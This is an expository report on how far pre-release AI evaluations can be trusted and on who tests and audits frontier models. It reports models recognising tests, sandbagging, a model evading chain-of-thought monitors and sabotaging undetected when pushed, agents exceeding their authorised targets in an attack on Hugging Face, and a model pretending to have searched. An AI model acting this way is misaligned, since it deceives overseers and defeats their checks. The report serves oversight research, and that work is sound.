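In biology, each test run may be a person working in a laboratory for weeks, so large samples are hard to get. Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial of its kind, which compared novices with and without AI models. Its 153 participants each had up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

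The completion rate for the core tasks was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's.

The trial had little statistical power because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the specialists and experienced forecasters it surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So if the models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would probably have missed it.

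The researchers then pooled the results of all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. This estimate uses more of the data, but they chose the analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent contests, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

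The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p-value 5.9%). Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider and the p-value was 2.5%. But the team tested four tasks separately, and four independent tests at a 5% threshold have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

In the trial, the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to complete the work in eight weeks, and they probably did not increase success by more than about 2.6 times. This is useful because forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial does not rule out a smaller benefit, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the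 result as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, and the trial did not cover people with laboratory experience.

The trial's result can't show that a model released in 2026 is safe. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, focusing on a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA and joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The 12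 successes are 41% of that group, though those 29 may also have been the more capable participants. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

Other evidence also suggests that the trial's result is out of date. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models had improved most on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that novices in the institute's internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Without a comparison group, though, such successes would not show how much the model helped.

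A newer trial addressed a different question and produced a much more precise estimate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices on computer-based biology problems and found that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Even the low end of that interval is a large effect. But the participants did no laboratory work, and the models again dated from 2025. No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described one as future research.

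Such a trial is hard to finish before a model's release. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running (METR, 2026). METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. In the meantime, developers would release models on weaker evidence and tighten the safeguards if a trial later found a danger. METR accepts that this works only when a release is reversible, which rules out models the public can download.

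## When behaviour in tests misleads

A test can give the same result on every run and still give a misleading picture of the model that people will use. The evaluators may have failed to bring out the model's abilities, the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently, or the tasks may have been faulty or too unlike real attacks, and repeating the test doesn't fix any of these problems.

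The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, concluded in February that reliable safety testing before release had become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

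### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. Evaluators often have only days with a model, while users will have months and can copy whatever works for others. Charnock and colleagues point out that if evaluators can test only the version on sale, its safeguards may hide its real ability, and request limits may leave evaluators with too few runs.

The gap can also widen after release, even if the developer never changes the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks or letting it use more computing power for each answer. Customers and criminals can use some of these techniques too, for example by adding better tools or spending ten times as much on each attempt. The harness alone accounts for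 the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Evaluators can often recognise weak elicitation from the failed attempts. The model may have refused, misread the instructions, struggled with a badly designed tool, or run out of budget while still making progress, as it did in five of the specimen report's failures. A success rate that keeps rising with the budget is another sign that the evaluators have not reached the model's limit.

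In the specimen case, rerunning those five attempts with ten times the budget would cost up to $45,000. If the model still failed, the evaluators would have better reason to think it could not do more with that harness. They could then ask a second team to try a different harness, or train the model further on similar tasks. But evaluators can't try tools that don't exist yet, so a reassuring result needs an expiry date, and the developer should repeat the test when better tools appear.

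### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or behave badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions hurt nobody. The first case is usually more dangerous for a release decision because it can make an unsafe model look safe.

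In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. They measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Anthropic found a rise from 20% to 80% while training Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the two results came from different tests, they do not show which company's model was more aware.

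Counting such remarks misses models that recognise a test without writing it down. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked models directly. It showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had each model judge which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

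Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. This assumes the models answered honestly. The scores also depend on which transcripts are used. In one experiment, about 11% of the variation in the ratings came from which model had produced the real-use transcripts, because all the judges found some models' transcripts more natural than others'.

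OpenAI compared its GPT-5.2 model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe:

| What the researchers measured | In traditional tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| How often GPT-5.2, when asked, classified a transcript as a test | 98.9 to 100% | 5.38% |
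| How often its reasoning said that it was in a test of its behaviour | 1.2 to 26.8% (behaviour tests only) | 0.018% |
| How often it reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored | 0.84 to 76% | 0.12% |

The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

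These figures show that GPT-5.2 could recognise tests, but not whether it behaved differently in them. Still, there is evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which a model's safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness.

An excellent score on a behaviour test therefore calls for some caution. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This may be a real improvement, but six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its behaviour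 tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The company also advised readers to consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

Evaluators can remove obvious clues from their tests and report how recognisable each test is. They can also simulate deployment. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for misbehaviour. Rates of evaluation awareness in these simulations were within 2.6 times those in real use.

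When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It also predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, but the real figure was 35.2.

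Simulated deployment is useful for estimating how often ordinary misbehaviour will occur, but much less useful for rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The developer also has the best data. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, but estimates based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's recent data.

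A model could also deliberately underperform in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Sandbagging and weak elicitation both lower the score, so evaluators can't tell from the score alone which one occurred.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

One way to tell the difference is to read the model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before it answers or acts. These can show whether a model refused a task, suspected a test, planned to cheat, or tried hard and failed. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has credited such monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misbehaviour. Several of the company's researchers, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". It works only as long as the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

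OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The system card calls the decline in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

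OpenAI ran some monitoring tests without interfering and others in which it pushed Astra to evade the monitors. The decline also appeared in the standard tests, according to passages of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. When pushed, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

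OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so these results do not show that it underperforms without being told to. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in tests. But good behaviour in tests is less reassuring when a model is harder to read, because evaluators are less likely to notice if it behaved well only because it recognised the test.

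The cause of the decline is less clear. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly and so allows more reasoning without written steps. Forkast attributes the less readable reasoning to this design. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the precedent alarmed them most, because other companies might extend the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

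Evaluators should still read the reasoning, since a written plan to fail a test is strong evidence that something is wrong. They should put little weight on finding no such plan, especially with a model like Astra. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that do not depend on written reasoning. Auditors can check the model's actions against the logs, for example, or examine its internal workings if the developer allows it.

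### Faulty benchmarks

A flawed test can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding benchmark, did both. It contains 500 problems from real open-source software, and a model gets credit for a problem if its fix passes hidden automated tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly in the tests. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the instructions did not. For example, one problem's tests accepted only solutions containing a function with a particular name, which the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were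 not in the instructions.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full set, although the unaudited problems may contain more. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to measure further progress.

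Some models were scoring too high because they had seen the answers in training, which evaluators call contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model referred from memory to release notes that mentioned the setting the hidden tests required. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory.

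OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so incomplete that a partial fix can pass. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if they solved every sound one. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

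These are coding benchmarks, but OpenAI notes that it uses evaluation results in safety decisions, and that flawed results can misrepresent a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Tests of dangerous abilities have faults too, as the international network found in its hacking exercise.

A task that every model fails may be hard or broken, and only someone who works through it can tell. Before using a task, evaluators should have a person complete it and check that the scoring accepts more than one correct solution. They should also read a sample of successful attempts, because flaws that make a task too easy go unreported. New, private tasks reduce contamination. If evaluators have to use public ones, they can test for contamination by asking the model to recall the solution from a few words of the problem, as OpenAI did.

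### Settings unlike real use

Success on an undefended network, such as UK AISI's mock company, may overstate the danger to a bank whose security staff would notice and stop the attack at the third step. Evaluators can estimate how much this matters by asking professional defenders to mark in the logs where they would have intervened. A better but more expensive method is to add working alarms and defenders to the test and report a separate score for attacks that succeed unnoticed.

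Simulations can also understate danger. A real attacker can help the model when it gets stuck, or combine several models.

The form of a test can also affect results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety could differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the response format, such as multiple choice or open-ended answers. It also found that testing a model only through its direct interface misrepresents how safe it will be as an agent. Customers may also modify the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models retrained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on benchmarks. Evaluators should therefore test both the bare model and the whole product, with the tools and permissions that customers will have.

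### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A demonstrated capability is strong evidence that a model has that capability, because poor testing can easily hide an ability but can rarely create one. A model that takes over a network was able to do so, but a failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with the evaluators' prompts, tools and budget. The failure is stronger evidence of inability if the evaluators worked hard to get the model to succeed.

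According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards without proof of danger is sensible when the possible harm is severe and the safeguards are not too burdensome. But nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a developer that treated every unanswered question as a danger would never release anything.

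Failures can still be good evidence. If a model fails a task even after several skilled teams have trained it for that task, removed its safeguards and given it a generous budget, it probably can't do the task with current tools. The evidence is stronger if the model also fails much easier versions, because a slightly better harness is then unlikely to make it succeed at the original task.

A model's success on a test proves little if the model remembered the answer from its training data, exploited a mistake in the scoring, or used a password that someone had left in the test files. Even a genuine success shows only the ability the task required, and a real attack may need much more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that completing a task does little by itself to show when a model will attempt it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment conditions would allow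 serious harm.

Behaviour tests are harder to interpret than capability tests. Even one harmful act in a realistic test is a reason to investigate. A harmful act in an obviously artificial test is weaker evidence than a successful hack in a capability test, because the model may have treated the situation as a game. A clean record may only mean that the model recognised the tests.

In the specimen report, the two takeovers are good evidence that the model can take over a small, undefended network, because two people read the logs and excluded the attempt that used the leaked password. The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in four of the ten attempts. These mentions hardly weaken the finding about its ability, since knowing about a test does not give a model the skill to pass it. They would matter a great deal if the developer claimed that the model would never attack a network unasked.

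## Who ran the test and who checked it

How much to trust a result depends partly on who produced it. Anyone who receives one should ask how much the testers could see, whether they knew how to test for the danger in question, what they stood to gain or lose, and who could have stopped publication.

| Source | Access | Expertise | Interest in the outcome | Who can suppress the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
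| The developer's own test | Everything, at every stage of training | Knows the model best, but may lack specialists in fields such as virology | Wants to release and sell the model | The developer |
| An evaluator the developer chose | Whatever the contract allows, from queries only to nearly what an employee sees | Often strong on test methods, with a small staff | Needs the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for income | The developer, if the contract lets it approve or redact the report |
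| A government institute | In Britain and the United States, whatever developers agree to provide, often with safeguards reduced | Can draw on classified knowledge of attackers; budgets vary widely | Sells nothing, but its government may want to help domestic companies or avoid embarrassment | The government, and the developer if the agreement gives it a say |
| An auditor with a legal duty | Whatever the law guarantees | Few people are qualified so far | May take its fee from the company it audits | The developer cannot cancel the audit, but the law may let it keep parts of the report private |

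A developer can also benefit from an alarming result, because a claim that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises the model. An admission is more credible when it doesn't benefit the company, as when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Who ran the test also matters more for some findings than for others. In the specimen report, anyone with the logs can confirm that the model took over the network in two of its ten attempts. If it had failed all ten, readers would have to trust that the evaluators had tried hard to make it succeed, and a developer with a planned launch date has little reason to do that.

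### What an outside reader changed

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 offers an unusual chance to compare a developer's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what Anthropic wrote in each version about how much AI had sped up its own research. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speed-up was significant but had not reached a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible.

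The public sentence was defensible, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

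METR then made its own estimate, using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on redacted material. It also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

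Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a safety reason, but an outsider cannot tell whether a particular redaction protects the public or the company.

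METR's estimate deserves more trust than Anthropic's public statement, because METR saw the private data and could publish a conclusion that the company might not like. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for evaluations. But developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering, so losing a developer's goodwill would still hurt it.

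### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company as part of a wider proposal for slowing AI development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't judge from the model alone. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack supports its argument.

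Anthropic was the first to carry out the promise. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The restriction on architecture could matter, because a change in architecture may have made Astra's reasoning harder to read.

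Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may dispute those redactions publicly without revealing what was removed. These are better terms than METR had in June, when OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The November review of Anthropic's research speed began earlier, under separate terms that let the company redact any non-public information. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will therefore better show how the new terms work.

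METR's terms don't apply to Anthropic's other evaluators. The company is creating three tiers:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report on these terms.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.
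- **Third tier:** evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier. METR is the only one so far.

A reader who sees that "independent evaluators" examined an Anthropic model should find out which tier they were in. If SecureBio found a serious problem, Anthropic could in principle keep the finding private.

Security professionals disagreed about how much six people can do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably miss things. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell noted that banks get whole teams with rotating staff. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement and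 hoped it would become standard. Krell also thought six evaluators were better than none. His advice to treat their findings as those of a pilot seems right.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach, but OpenAI does not appear to have published comparable terms. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more flexible. Until OpenAI publishes its terms, its promise adds little to the credibility of its test results.

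### A proposal for auditing whole companies

An embedded evaluator works on terms that the company can change. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal system, in which independent auditors would have access to confidential information. The auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models and data or tampering with them, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo.

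The proposal's main argument is that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. The public version of a model may be well protected while employees use a more dangerous version with wider permissions. A company may also relax a filter after the audit. Or it may guard its public service but leave the model's weights on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without filters.

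In the specimen case, an auditor would confirm the two takeovers and also check whether release candidate 3 is the version customers will get, whether staff already use it without filters, and whether managers followed the company's own release procedure.

Auditors would need much more than access to the model for this. Brundage and colleagues list training and test logs, records of computing use, incident reports, internal risk assessments, decision records and interviews with staff. Companies could protect their secrets by having auditors work on monitored laptops or on company premises. The auditors' test environment should prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count this against it, as financial auditors do.

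The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. The access levels AL1 to AL3 are separate and describe only what an evaluator can see. A high AAL does not mean a company is safe, because an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
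|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; complete safety cases; samples of logs; staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
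| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their internal workings, with continuous monitoring and a right to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

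Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. Their cost estimates are very uncertain. METR's position at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in some ways, because its staff can see internal systems over a long period. It falls short of AAL-3, which would require full access to every model and the authority to examine any process.

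Audit conclusions also go out of date. For example, an AAL-1 audit might conclude that evaluators found no evidence, in three weeks, that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion would no longer be a safe basis for a decision once the developer gave the system new tools. The proposal would therefore have auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and withdraw or downgrade the conclusion when one of those conditions changes.

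Payment is harder to get right. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but they accept that an auditor may still fear losing the next contract. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company, and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees can count as a threat to its independence. AI auditors would struggle to stay below that limit. A firm that served six developers equally and had no other clients would get about 17% of its income from each. It would be better for a common fund to pay the auditor and for somebody other than the developer to choose it.

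### The White House Accord and the Illinois law

Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The accord is voluntary. On 3 December they met administration officials to set dates, which CNA lists from a White House statement:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing internal controls. The controls should ensure that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways.
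- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum standards for these controls in place. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These deadlines are close, so outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies met them. But if nobody specifies what the audit must include, a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm for a brief review of documents. CNA's summary does not mention what the auditor may see, who receives the findings or what happens if they are bad. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press.

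It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with "auditors or evaluators", which would presumably include METR. The White House statement refers to hiring an external auditor, which may exclude METR because it accepts no fee.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires yearly audits starting in 2028. A developer cannot simply drop a legally required audit when money is short or a launch is near, but the requirement does not by itself make the auditor independent. Officials who rely on these audits will need to know who chose and paid the auditor, what access the auditor had, and whether they are reading the full report. A federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, also includes independent audits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*.

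Neither arrangement can help with a release decision in December 2026. For now, a decision-maker has to rely on the developer, the evaluators the developer has chosen, and government institutes.

### How independent the government testers are

Government testers don't depend on a developer for income, but they answer to politicians. In the United States, the director of the NSA helps set the classified cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 and then decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside this process has the expertise and standing to catch a mistake. If the benchmark left out an important kind of attack, the NSA could apply it correctly to every model and still miss the danger.

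The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't need money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

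Adding another assessor takes time and money. The government has a covered model for at most 30 days before trusted partners get it, so a ten-day outside review would use a third of that period. The federation acknowledges the burden but considers it manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This addresses the expense better than the delay. The assessors could save time by examining the benchmark and threshold before any model arrives, and reviewing individual models only when the result is close or the developer disputes it.

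These centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* describes a centre's close relationship with its sponsoring agency as a strength, because it keeps the centre's work in line with government priorities. That closeness is less of an advantage when the centre's job is to find fault with its sponsor. A different sponsor, or a right to report disagreements to Congress, would help.

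CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its research. The White House has reportedly asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. According to the Associated Press, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was filling in.

Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or have findings altered or softened to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, also objected to treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He said this drew attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Defenders of the arrangement say working more closely with the president's staff could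 give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both effects are possible, but the report gives no example of an altered finding, and its account of the new reporting line comes from two unnamed people. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carries the same story, so it isn't independent confirmation. The halt in publication is better documented and more damaging. The centre could send its results to a White House office and still publish them, and regular publication would make it easier to notice if its findings became milder.

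### When to ask a second team

A second team can catch errors that the first team missed or had a reason to overlook. Ten more attempts in the specimen case would cost about $9,000 in computing, plus staff time, which is little compared with the cost of a wrong release decision. But nobody can repeat everything. The following procedure is a suggestion based on the problems described so far.

1. **Choose the findings that could change the decision.** A second team is most useful when a result is near a threshold, when the party that produced it benefits from it, or when the developer could not reverse the release. Reassuring failures should usually come before successes, because a second person can often confirm a success by reading the logs.
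2. **Choose a team that the first team and the developer do not control.** It should use its own harness at first. Two teams that share a harness may repeat the same mistake.
3. **Tell the team what it needs to run the test.** This includes the threat, the exact model version, the state of the safeguards, the computing budget and the scoring rule. Someone should also check that both teams received the same model.
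4. **Withhold what could influence its judgement.** The team should not know the first team's score, which attempts failed, where the developer's threshold lies or which result the developer hopes for. It should submit its score and logs before it learns any of this.
5. **Exchange methods if the results differ.** Each team then runs the other's harness and scores a sample of the other's logs. If the gap disappears when they use the same harness, elicitation was probably the cause. If they score the same log differently, the problem is the scoring rule.
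6. **Publish both results.** The report should give each team's score, interval and method, along with the causes they found and the disagreements they could not resolve. Averaging the scores would hide a difference in elicitation. To judge what a model can do, decision-makers should normally use the higher score, provided that both teams agree the successes were genuine.

Suppose the second team in the specimen case sees no takeovers in ten attempts, where the first team saw two. The difference is too small to show that either team was wrong. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 47% of the time, and a model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. An accurate report from the developer would give both results and state that the second does not refute the first. The first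 team's logs would still be proof that the model can take over the network.

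## Setting thresholds for release, restriction and pause

Two teams can agree that a model sometimes takes over a small network and still disagree about whether to release it. Developers try to settle such disagreements before the results arrive by setting capability thresholds. A usable threshold states six things:

- the capability, including who could do what with the model, and what other tools it is being compared with
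- the measure, meaning the test, the harness, the computing budget and the number of attempts
- the margin for error, including what happens if the confidence interval includes the threshold
- the action that follows
- who decides, and who can veto the decision
- what evidence would lift the restriction or pause

The developer in the specimen case could have written this before the test: "If the 95% confidence interval for the rate of test network takeovers, with safeguards off, extends above 10%, only vetted customers get the model. The head of safety decides. The restriction ends when more attempts bring the whole interval below 10%, or when two outside teams each spend a week failing to get past the safeguards." The interval for two takeovers in ten attempts extends far above 10%, so the developer would restrict the model, and nobody could reargue whether two successes were enough.

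*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing each measure of danger with a measure of protection. If the danger reaches a stated level, the safeguards must reach a stated level too. A developer that can't achieve this should pause development or deployment until it can.

### The thresholds now in use

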